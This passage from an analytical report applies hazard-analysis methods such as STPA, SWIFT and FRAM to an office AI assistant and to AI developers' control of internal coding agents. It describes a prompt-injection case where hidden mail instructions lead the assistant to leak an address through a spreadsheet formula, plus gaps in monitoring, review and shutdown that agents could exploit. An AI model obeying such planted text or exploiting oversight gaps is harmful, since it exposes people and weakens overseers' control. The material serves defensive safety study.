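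The nearest thing to a trial is *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which concerns sorting problems after they appear. The researchers ran an early version of an auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors, and used ratings adapted from FMEA to decide which warnings a person should see. They replaced FMEA's detection rating with one for exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long it lasts. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. That left people far fewer findings to review, but the rules themselves produced the split, so it doesn't show that the 10,210 were harmless. The monitors also couldn't tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference.

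Boston and colleagues set their quality monitors to flag only unusually poor results, reasoning that unusually low confidence in reading a document is worrying but unusually high confidence is not. That is a reasonable choice for an auditing agent, but such monitors would miss the problem in the office.

### Harm from failure and harm from competence

An FMEA entry starts with a component that does its job badly or not at all, so it covers only harm caused by failure. In the home address example, the harm came from the assistant's competence, since every part of it did its job.

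An analyst who went through the attachment reader would list ways it could read badly, such as "cannot open the file", "skips a page" and "misreads a figure", and so would miss the address the assistant worked out. Accuracy tests would miss it too, because the address is correct.

The scores can even fall as risk rises. Suppose the supplier's next model misreads invoices less often, so the occurrence rating for that row falls from 6 to 2 and the product from 150 to 50. The risk register now shows less risk than before the upgrade, even though the same upgrade may well have made the assistant better at working out where people live.

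One answer is to define failure more broadly. Pan and colleagues count privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures, so by their definition an address that reaches the wrong person is a failure of the whole system. A team that lists "withholds private details" among the assistant's functions will have a row for it, much as a HAZOP team can widen the design intent. The detection column then makes the team say how the company would notice a leak. But the team has to think of adding that row. Unsafe actions is the closest of the twelve listed modes, but its warning signs are activity outside the agent's scope, access to credentials and attempts at destructive commands, none of which need occur in the office case, where every action is permitted.

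*From nuclear safety to LLM security* describes the underlying difference between the methods. FMECA begins with a list of failure modes and works out their effects, whereas HAZOP prompts analysts to imagine what could go wrong. SWIFT resembles HAZOP in this respect. A what-if question doesn't have to be about a fault, so it can concern something the assistant does too well.

Here are some entries that a SWIFT study of the assistant might produce.

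| Category | What if... | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating errors | an employee sends a draft without reading it? | Training | Ask for confirmation before a message leaves the company |
| Changes by suppliers | the supplier replaces the model overnight? | None | Require notice, and repeat the study |
| Outsiders | a caller poses as a customer's relative, and the employee passes the question to the assistant? | Identity check by phone | Extend the check to questions about people who aren't customers |
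| Leaks of unknown origin | a home address gets out, and the database log shows that nobody looked it up? | None | List the other places an address could come from, and test whether the assistant can find it there |

The last category adapts "process upsets of unspecified origin" from the original chemical list. Most of the other categories on that list name a kind of error, malfunction or loss, so a team that followed them closely would go back to looking for faults. This one lets people start from a bad result without knowing its cause. It gives the office team its best chance, because a search for other sources of addresses leads to the attachments. Someone must still think of home addresses and suspect the photographs.

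The checklist at the end of the category is a weaker safeguard because the leader compiles it largely from past incidents and existing guidance.

### Who should be in the room

A what-if study depends on its participants, so choosing them is part of the method. The UK Ministry of Defence, writing about ships, calls for at least one person with technical expertise and one or two with operating experience. For the office assistant, that would mean a developer and a couple of employees who use it. They would probably find the careless draft and the overnight change of model.

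The home address hazard is harder to find because the relevant knowledge is spread across several people. An employee who handles the mail knows what people attach to it. A model tester knows how much models can infer from a picture. A worker at a shelter for victims of domestic violence knows how far a former partner may go to find an address. Each of them could easily miss the hazard alone, but they might find it together in a few minutes of conversation.

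Teams often leave out the people at risk. Each of the workshops that Potts and colleagues ran had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, but no patient, although the service's governance board did include patient representatives. In the office, the people at risk are the correspondents, who never chose to use the assistant. Eight seats aren't enough for everyone, but experts who can't attend can send questions for the checklist in advance, which would suit the shelter worker. A team can also ask a language model for questions, though the team still has to decide which ones to take seriously.

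The rule about writing questions down before answering them matters even more here than in a plant. If somebody asks whether the assistant could tell where a photograph was taken, a colleague will probably say it can't. An engineer who says a pipe can't carry acid can point to the drawing, but a claim that a general-purpose model can't do something is a guess until somebody tries it, so the recorder should log it as a test to run. The team could run this test during the meeting with a few photographs from participants' phones.

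## STPA: starting from losses and examining control

The what-if question that came closest to the home address started from a bad result, an unexplained leak. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from bad results too. The team lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, diagrams who or what gives instructions in the system, and works out how those instructions could lead to the outcomes. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the method on a theory of accidents she developed in the early 2000s.

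### Accidents without a broken part

Analyzing a system part by part, as FMEA does, works if the parts behave the same way together as they do apart. Leveson and Thomas think that was close enough to true of older electromechanical machines, but not of systems that depend heavily on software. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. This happened even though the pilot followed his orders and the software worked as designed.

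Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes such accidents to inadequate control. Control means anything that keeps a system within safe limits, including a pilot, a program, a maintenance procedure or a regulator. A broken part is only one of the ways control can be lost. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article published by the computing association USENIX, explains the idea with four conditions from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The Navy pilot's model was wrong, since apparently nobody knew that the software could swap missiles.

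Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that most accidents in complex systems come from parts that all work as designed. They support this with one outage at Google and give no count of accidents, so "many" is safer than "most", though it is still enough to justify a method that doesn't start from failures.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

In the first of STPA's four steps, the team identifies everyone with a stake in the system, asks what each of them values, and turns each value into a loss. A loss must not name a component or a cause. "The database leaks" is therefore not a loss, but "a customer comes to harm" is. For the office assistant, take this loss:

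- **L-1:** A customer or correspondent suffers injury or harassment.

The company could also list the disclosure of private data itself as a loss, but using injury here makes it easier to tell the loss from the hazard.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the system, so the team must decide where the system ends. That depends on what the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can't control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but can control whether radioactive material gets out. The office company can't control who wishes a customer harm, but it has some control over what leaves the office. So the hazard is:

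- **H-1:** The office releases private details about a person to somebody with no right to them. [L-1]

The label in brackets links the hazard to its loss. Leveson and Thomas advise teams to keep the list to about seven to ten hazards and to leave out causes. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because the hazard should state what unsafe means. A team that wrote "the assistant retrieves the wrong customer's record" would be naming one cause of the hazard, and could easily overlook the others later.

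The team then turns each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. Here, the office must not release a person's private details to anybody with no right to them. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If the office does release such details, somebody must notice and warn the person in time.

### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure. The diagram places each controller above the things it controls, with arrows pointing down for control actions (instructions) and up for feedback. Other information can arrive from the side. Each controller has a way of choosing its actions and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A downward arrow shows only that a controller can give an instruction, so the team must still consider what happens if nobody follows it.

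For the office, the structure might contain four controllers.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model | Update the model | Error reports |
| Administrator | The assistant | Set its permissions | Activity log |
| Employee | The assistant | Give it a request; approve or reject a draft | Summaries and drafts |
| Assistant | The company's mail | Send a message; file a mail | Delivery notices and replies |

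The customer database and incoming mail are sources of information for the assistant, so the photographs in the attachments reach it from the side.

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw before any further analysis. In this one, the administrator gets no notice when the supplier updates the model, so she may leave in place permissions she set for a less capable one. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a Google diagram with only four boxes that immediately showed that one controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions.

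### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, the team looks for situations in which each control action would lead to a hazard. An action can do so in four ways, shown here for "send a message".

| Kind | Unsafe control action in the office |
|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant doesn't forward a customer's request to remove a contact from her account, and the contact can still receive her details |
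| Given when it leads to a hazard | The assistant sends private details about a person to a recipient with no right to them |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant answers a question about a customer before the employee has checked who is asking |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The assistant keeps sending weekly delivery updates to a contact after the customer has removed him |

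The last kind applies only to actions that go on for some time, so it can apply to a regular series of updates but not to a single message.

Each entry needs to state the context that makes the action unsafe, because designers would not have included an action that was always unsafe. The team also records an entry when a safeguard already exists, since in the worst case the safeguard might not work. The second row therefore stays in the table even though an employee approves each draft.

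Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete" because an instruction is either missing or given, and if it is given, the problem can be giving it at all in that situation (or its size or direction), its timing, or how long it lasts. But the four kinds cover only the ways a listed action can go wrong. The team may still overlook a situation or leave an action off the diagram.

Each unsafe action gives a constraint on its controller. The second row becomes:

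- **C-1:** The assistant must not send private details about a person to a recipient with no right to them.

### Loss scenarios and outdated pictures

In the fourth step, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may break down, use a bad rule for choosing actions, receive an unsafe instruction from a higher-level controller, or have an inaccurate model of the process it controls. The team also considers cases where a correct instruction gets lost or the process doesn't respond to it.

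A controller's wrong picture often comes from feedback. In Thomas (2024), the Mars Polar Lander's unsafe action is the command to shut off its engines in the air, and the false touchdown signal is the feedback that gave the computer its wrong picture. Accurate feedback can also lead to a wrong picture. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, where the wheels may stop turning for a moment while the anti-skid system works. A brake controller that receives a correct reading of zero wheel speed could then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake.

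The handbook leaves much of this step to the analyst's skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a conference session by Google staff, goes through a version of it. The team takes an unsafe action, assumes the feedback was correct, and asks why the controller would still act that way. It then asks how the feedback could have been wrong, how a correct instruction could fail to arrive, and how one could arrive but have no effect.

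The second unsafe action in the office could happen like this. A customer has left a violent partner. She phones to say that he must no longer receive anything about her account, and the employee who takes the call writes this in the phone log, which the assistant doesn't read. The contact list still marks the partner as authorised. A few days later he writes to ask where her next parcel is going. The assistant looks up her new address in the database and sends it to him.

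The assistant's information about who may receive her details was out of date. The log recorded the call, the database released a record its permissions allowed, and the assistant answered the question it received, so an FMEA of these parts would probably find nothing wrong. One remedy would be to connect the phone log to the contact list and have the assistant recheck the list before it sends an address.

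### The constraint and the source of the address

Now suppose the customer never gave the office her new address. She only sent a photograph of a damaged parcel, taken beside her window, and the assistant works out the address from the view. Nobody on the team knew it could do that. Permission checks on the database don't prevent this, because the assistant never looks up the address there.

The message still violates C-1, because C-1 restricts what a message discloses and to whom, regardless of where the assistant got the information. A safeguard that follows the constraint closely, such as holding back any message that gives a private address to an unverified recipient, works the same way whether the address came from the database, a scanned receipt or a photograph. A HAZOP team could reach the same safeguard by writing the design intent as an outcome, but HAZOP's procedure doesn't require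 that. STPA leads a team there by default, because its rules don't allow a hazard to name causes.

The constraint only states what must not happen, so a safeguard has to enforce it. A filter that looks for street names would miss "the flat above the bakery opposite the station". Any check also has to establish who has a right to the details. If it uses the same outdated contact list, it will treat the former partner as an authorised recipient and let the message through, just as an alarm that depends on a faulty meter stays silent. The company would therefore need both the constraint on messages and the repair to the contact list identified in the loss scenario.

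### Rules for an agent's tools

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (January 2026) work out how to turn STPA's results into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

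Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA's early steps. They list the people affected, including the other people at the meeting, and what each group values. They invert these values into losses, so privacy becomes a leak of private information, and prompt news becomes a delay in hearing about changes. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements against it. Finally, they turn the requirements into two precise rules:

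- Event details are private to the people attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and every mail must leave out whatever is private to its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must at once send one mail to every attendee.

In STPA's terms, the first rule prevents an unsafe message and the second prevents a missing one.

A program separate from the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block some sequences, such as putting private data into an email, and require others, such as sending an email after a change. Some safe actions would go ahead without confirmation, and the user would decide doubtful cases. For this to work, the tools would have to label their data, for example as private or public. Doshi and colleagues prefer such fixed rules to a second model that judges each message, because that model can also make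 mistakes, and a persistent attacker may need only one mistake to succeed.

The clause about derived information matters most for the home address. If the customer's photograph is private to her and the office, an address deduced from it is private too, and the program would block it from reaching the former partner even if nobody had foreseen the deduction.

This is difficult in practice for two reasons. First, the model works from a text that includes everything the agent has read, so any of it may have influenced any sentence the agent writes. If the program treats every later message as derived from the photograph, it will block ordinary replies, and if it tries to track influence more finely, it may miss the deduction. Second, the rule depends on how the source is labeled. A photograph the customer had posted on a public web page would carry the label "public", and the address the model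 deduced from it would too, unless somebody set a stricter rule.

So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the approach only on a formal model. They described the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for checking designs by searching all the cases up to a set size. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With the rules, it found none, and safe sequences such as rescheduling an event and notifying people were still possible. This shows that the rules prevent these leaks if the labels are right and the program intercepts every tool call. The program that would do this for a real agent was still only planned.

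The steps they describe for their adaptation also leave out STPA's control structure and its four kinds of unsafe action, so finding the behaviour that leads to a loss depends more on what the analysts happen to think of.

### Why a short list of losses might transfer

The office case suggests why STPA may suit general-purpose models better than methods that begin with functions or components. Nobody can list everything such a model can do, and each new version may add abilities. The losses people consider unacceptable change much less. Customers do not want strangers to know where they live, whether or not the assistant can read photographs. A team can therefore write a list of losses that stays valid when the model's abilities change.

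The list of control actions is manageable as well. The office diagram has six, which with four kinds of unsafe action each gives

$$6 \times 4 = 24$$

questions, compared with 420 prompts in the HAZOP. The comparison flatters STPA somewhat, because each of its questions takes much longer to answer. The team has to find the situations in which an action would be unsafe, and then the scenarios behind each one. But the number of questions doesn't grow when the model learns something new. If harm can reach the outside world only through a few actions, then a company can put its safeguards on those actions and worry less about which ability lies behind them.

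The list of losses can still be incomplete. If the company consults only its managers, it may list lost revenue and damage to its reputation but leave out harm to correspondents, who aren't its customers. Leveson and Thomas count any outcome unacceptable to any stakeholder as a possible loss, but this helps only if someone identifies the stakeholders.

A harder problem is that a short list of losses for the model itself would be too vague to use. If anybody can use a model for anything, the possible losses include nearly every harm one person can do to another, and a team can't tell from "the model helps somebody cause harm" which instruction to examine. The office list is useful because the office has a mailbox, a contact list and a known purpose. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task for a similar reason. The wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it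 hard to state precise safety requirements. The case for starting from losses is therefore stronger for a company that deploys a model than for its developer, who doesn't know all the systems others will connect it to. A developer can still study its own organisation as a system, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* does in part.

### Google's experience

Google claims that STPA can discover "unknown unknowns" in pure software systems. It first used the method in 2020. In its pilot, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects, according to *STPA at Google*, a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The report concludes that an analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

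If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which is little for a company of Google's size. The claim about incidents is harder to judge because the incidents had already happened, and a flaw is much easier to recognise once it has caused an outage. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he isn't neutral.

A 2021 incident at Google illustrates such a flaw. Google limits the computing resources each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. The unsafe control action is lowering the limit below what the service needs. The program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a limit that was far too low. The system held the change back for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it notified nobody, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect.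 Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program chose a limit, and much less to how the usage figure reached it.

A case in which Google found the flaw before any incident is better evidence. Klein and colleagues describe a system that copies road closures from an outside provider to Google Maps. It compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences, assuming that the map matched the previous list. If one closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison would show no difference and the system would never resend it. Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed, although an update did have to go missing first. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and the team fixed the design before the flaw caused an incident.

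Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios in all. They don't say how many hazards the analyses missed, so the figures show that STPA finds real problems but don't show that it finds most of them. Trials that compare STPA with other methods address how much it misses more directly.

Google also found STPA hard to teach. Holthaus, who worked on the training, reports that people in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. A typical structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, so it has to leave out a great deal. About half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most participants didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Google is still teaching STPA, and Klein, Barroso and Holtaus offered an afternoon workshop on it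 in March 2026 (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026).

Google's success may not carry over fully to AI. Holthaus writes that building scenarios narrows the search from millions of lines of code to the few hundred where a harmful decision takes place. Engineers can read and fix those lines. If an analysis of the office assistant traces an unsafe message back to the language model, the team has no such lines to read. They can constrain what the assistant sends, but usually can't tell from the model's workings what else it might do.

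### Paths missing from the diagram

The team asks its questions only about the arrows in its diagram. In the office diagram, the assistant affects the outside world by sending messages, and C-1 restricts those. But suppose the assistant can also write spreadsheet formulas, an ability nobody had considered. An employee asks it for a table of deliveries, and an incoming mail contains hidden instructions from the former partner. The assistant adds a formula that requests a page from the former partner's website and includes the customer's address in the request. When the employee opens the file, the spreadsheet program sends him the address. The assistant has sent no message, so a check on messages does not detect the leak.

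H-1 still describes what went wrong, because the office has released private details to somebody with no right to them. But the diagram shows the table as information for the employee, and nobody asked how the table could act on anything outside the office. An unforeseen capability let the details leave through a connection that looked harmless on the diagram.

The problem also arises in systems without AI. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually show purely physical relationships, such as a fire spreading between neighbouring parts. The vibration that misled the Mars lander is another example, since no designer had meant the legs to send the computer a signal as they unfolded. An analyst has to add such links when building scenarios. With a general-purpose model, though, the missing links can depend on what the model can do, so changing the model can create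 new ones even when the equipment stays the same.

The handbook gives the team one good chance to notice them. The scenarios it tells analysts to consider include those in which a controller gives no instruction, but something responds as if it had. For the office, the team would ask how an address could leave when the assistant has sent no message. In an hour, they might list shared folders, calendar invitations and links that load automatically. Somebody who knew spreadsheets well might add formulas. As in the what-if study, the question is a good one, but the answers depend on who is in the room.

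The company can also depend less on the diagram by restricting what leaves the office. If office computers could reach only approved addresses, the formula's request would fail even if nobody had thought of formulas. This moves the constraint from the assistant's messages to the boundary of the system, where it covers more of the unknown paths. However, the restriction would make work harder for staff, who need the internet, and information could still leave through any gap in the boundary. It also wouldn't stop an employee from reading something on the screen and repeating it on the phone.

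## What system-level analyses of AI companies have found

The company with the office assistant uses a model that somebody else built. Model developers also use their own models internally, as agents that write code, run experiments and change the systems that will train and test later models. A few researchers have therefore applied STPA and related methods to a developer as a whole, analyzing its staff, agents and rules together.

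*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) is the broadest of these studies. It examines how a developer could lose control of its own coding agents, meaning that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an agent makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen gradually, without an agent escaping or refusing an order.

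In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius had already applied STPA to a narrower case, an imagined agent that ran experiments on confidential code. He traced one loss, that of the company's intellectual property, through one of 18 hazards and worked out causes for four unsafe control actions. Some causes were technical, such as a software bug, and others were organisational. In one scenario, the security team notices a problem but delays the shutdown because the company wants an urgent research task finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. Mylius found causes that were missing from a safety argument other researchers had sketched for the same setup, but this is a weak test of STPA because they never meant the sketch to be complete.

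### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a developer's internal records, so they described a generic company. They based it on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developers' reports on particular models, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

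The generic company has several safeguards. Automated monitors check the agents' activity and pass suspicious cases to a small team of people. Staff review code before it enters the shared codebase, some agents run in restricted environments, and employees can report worrying behaviour. The researchers asked which hazards remain with these safeguards in place. Because they combined what several companies had disclosed, any single company's public record probably has more gaps than the generic company's.

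The researchers decided against the older methods because HAZOP needs a clear design intent and failure mode analysis covers single components. They also argue that HAZOP doesn't account for an adversary and that fault trees need an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected numerical estimates as well, because loss of control has no equivalent to the standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data that analysts of cyberattacks have. No catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate.

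These are arguments from principle, and nobody ran the older methods on the same company. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "late" to "shut down the agent" would have reached one of the study's main findings. The study therefore shows that the chosen methods produce useful findings, but not that the rejected methods would have missed them.

### Checking the plan for missing controllers

The first of the three chosen methods, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and suits systems that are still only planned. The analyst takes a document describing who will control what and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

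AI developers don't publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one from their sources. In a first pass, they used only company publications and laws in force, and marked each element as stated, implied or absent. In a second pass, they compared what the plan requires with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. Where this evidence couldn't settle whether developers meet a requirement, the researchers proposed that developers disclose the answer. They report the first pass in detail but don't say how many requirements passed, failed or stayed open in the second.

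The first pass produced a table of 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents were fairly detailed about how companies monitor agents and enforce rules, but much less detailed about who maintains the rules. For example, they describe a mechanism that decides which commands an agent may run without approval, but they don't name anyone who updates its rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that many small exceptions have added up to much wider powers for the agent.

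Some duties had no named holder. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the regulator, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but the public record doesn't identify who in the company would file the report. It also doesn't identify who would assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, an assessment the law also requires.

The most striking gap concerns deployment decisions. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the documents name someone with the authority to widen a model's use but no one with the authority to narrow it, although their table is less clear-cut.

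| Decision | Who takes it | Feedback that person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise or restrict capability levels, training and deployment scope | Executive safety officer | None stated |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None stated |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model in use when confidence in it drops | Nobody named | None stated |

According to the first row, the safety officer can restrict deployment as well as expand it, so the gap is narrower than the researchers' wording suggests. Nobody is on record as responsible for pulling back a model already in use. This is still serious, because people discover many problems only after a model is in use. The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have given somebody this job without publishing the fact.

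### Correct orders that arrive too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a diagram with three controllers above the company's code: the oversight staff, a software engineer and the agent itself. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from the seven control actions in the diagram. In one of these, the oversight staff shut down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. Shutting it down is the right action, but it comes too late to undo the harm.

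The researchers give two kinds of cause for a delayed response, neither of which requires a component to fail. Staff may recognise the problem at once but be delayed by the company's approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them. Based on OpenAI's published account of its monitoring, the researchers put the delay between the end of an agent's session and review by a person at about 30 minutes. An agent that started another task immediately and took one action every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time. Staff may also merge its code before the monitor's result arrives.

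One resulting constraint is that the company must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before the agent can complete it. Otherwise, it must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks have caught up. Companies use agents for their speed, which this constraint would reduce, so there will be pressure to relax it.

The list of unsafe actions also includes shutting down a healthy agent. Besides interrupting work, a false alarm may make staff hesitate to issue or obey the next shutdown order.

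### Ordinary work that weakens the safeguards

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for harm that builds up even though nobody has given a wrong order. They describe the work as a set of functions, such as reviewing a code change, and record what each function needs, what limits it and what it passes on to others. The way each function is carried out varies. For example, a reviewer may read closely on Monday and skim on Friday, and both can be acceptable. The analysts ask what happens when several connected functions are all carried out at the least careful end of their normal range at the same time.

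Carlucci and colleagues described six functions. Four are daily activities: a developer assigns work to an agent, the agent writes and runs code, staff and automated tests decide what enters the codebase, and a monitoring team watches the agents. The other two, providing infrastructure and setting policies, are background functions. The researchers identified four patterns.

| Pattern | How the safeguards weaken |
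|---|---|
| Several controls drift together | Staff grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while agents write more code |
| A new model arrives suddenly | Employees start using the new model while the monitoring still suits the old one |
| Agents' work fills the codebase | Agents write more of the tests and examples by which staff judge later work, so an agent's bias can end up in the tests meant to catch it |
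| Review starts from the agent's explanation | A reviewer reads the agent's account of a change first and confirms it, instead of judging the code independently |

The first pattern is dangerous because the controls all loosen for the same reasons, such as pressure to work faster and tiredness with false alarms. Suppose a company has four checks that each miss one problem in ten, independently of one another. A problem gets past all four with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. If pressure doubles each check's miss rate to one in five, that probability rises sixteenfold, to $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. The real figure could be higher still, because the misses are unlikely to be independent. For example, a convincing explanation from the agent may mislead both the developer and the reviewer.

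The researchers dropped two further patterns. One, in which information leaves the company as a side effect of ordinary work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, in which the control software decays, came down to ordinary software maintenance. These exclusions show that the analysis could rule patterns out and how much its results depend on the assumed safeguards.

FRAM calls for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done, so they can't tell whether reviewers at any company defer to agents' explanations. Confirming this would require records kept over time, such as the number and age of exceptions or the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and only the developers have these.

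FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. The four patterns can arise without any agent working against the controls, but the analysis can't show what would happen if an agent deliberately exploited the same weaknesses. The method normally assumes that machines behave steadily, too, but the researchers had to drop that assumption because an agent's output varies as much as a person's and arrives much faster.

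### How much depends on the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and list different hazards from the same documents. Their own tables show signs of this. One of their eight hazards is that the agents work faster than the oversight staff can detect a problem and intervene. This describes the late shutdown almost exactly, but the table links the late shutdown to three other hazards instead.

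The researchers also used one language model to write about 250 loss scenarios, which people then checked, and another to sort them into 35 general types. They warn that using language models this way can skew which scenarios an analysis considers. The effect is probably strongest for unforeseen hazards, since a language model is most likely to suggest causes that people have already written about.

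Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer analysts some help with this step in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They took a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and tabulated how the AI could cause each part to go wrong. In one entry, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, so it obeys orders only when they don't interfere with its own goals. In another, the AI processes information much faster than the people in charge of it. Analysts can use the entries as prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

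The table covers only a system in operation. It leaves out the company's management, groups of interacting agents and AI systems that act as controllers, all of which matter at an AI developer. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the table is complete, and they know of no hazard analysis method that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Sean Fillingham worked on both this study and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent evidence that STPA suits these problems.

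Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had better access and applied STPA to three kinds of real AI system: a program that predicts infections in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the image generators, the lead researcher interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. Even so, they found that the analyst's values and simplifications affect the result, and that an analyst can leave out social causes. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. The analysts could still all miss the same hazard.

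None of the four studies measures how often the hazards it lists occur. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards, because they have no data on frequency or severity and think estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. They present the list as candidates for a developer to check against its own records.

### Safeguards that do not match the model

One of the eight hazards bears directly on unforeseen capabilities. It occurs when a company's safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model it has deployed.

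The hazard isn't defined by any particular capability, so the office team could have put it on its risk register before release, without suspecting that the assistant could infer home addresses from photographs. When users discovered that it could, the team would have had a new example of a hazard already on the register, and a rule for dealing with it.

Strictly speaking, the hazard is a mismatch between the model's abilities and the company's safeguards. Safeguards can happen to cover an ability the company doesn't know about, as a check on every outgoing address might. But a company that doesn't know what its model can do can't show that its safeguards match, so in practice it makes sense to treat ignorance of a capability as a hazard in its own right.

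Carlucci and colleagues derive three constraints from the hazard. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can cover. If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the model, examine everything it did while the safeguards fell short, repair the damage, and keep the model off until it has validated new safeguards.

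The second constraint lets a company act before it understands an ability. If an employee notices that the assistant has an address that isn't in the customer database, the company could stop the assistant from sending mail that same day and look for the explanation afterwards. The constraint also makes having no means of detection a defect that somebody has to fix. In the office diagram, the missing notice of model updates counts as such a defect, even if no update has caused trouble yet.

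Another hazard on the list, that somebody gives the agent a task beyond the range the company has validated it for, looks similar but wouldn't have covered the office case. The assistant inferred addresses while doing permitted work, so a limit on tasks wouldn't have prevented this.

The other two methods lead to the same problem. In the FRAM analysis, the sudden arrival of a new model is one way a mismatch can arise. The STECA table lists no source of feedback for the safety officer's decision about how widely to deploy a model, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that the model could do more than expected. These results come from the same people and documents, so they don't confirm each other. Rismani and colleagues provide somewhat more independent support. In their cases, they repeatedly found scenarios in which updates, retraining or wider use changed what a system could do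 faster than its safeguards changed. They call this class of scenario unique to AI, which seems too strong, since STPA already involves checking whether a controller's picture of the process is out of date. But the designers of older systems usually chose the new abilities, which isn't always the case when a model is retrained.

The constraint does not specify how to detect a mismatch. The study's STPA does not include testing a model, replacing it or updating the safeguards among its seven control actions, so the researchers never examined how somebody might do these things too late or not at all. The table links the hazard to 18 of the 22 unsafe actions, including shutting down an agent that is working normally, though it is hard to see how that would leave the safeguards weaker than the model. With so many links, the table is little help in deciding where a company should look first.

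The first constraint requires safeguards that match the model's *actual* capabilities. The third lets the company restart the model once it has validated the safeguards against the model's *demonstrated* capabilities, meaning those somebody has seen. An ability that has never come up in tests or in use is covered by the first constraint but not the third. A company could therefore meet every requirement it is able to check and still have safeguards that don't match what the model can do.

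"Match" is also vague unless the company specifies a use. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image generators, which people can use for almost anything. When they drew the system boundary around use of the generator in general, it was too loose for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing a particular output, such as a storyboard. A developer that sells a general-purpose model has the same problem with its safeguards.

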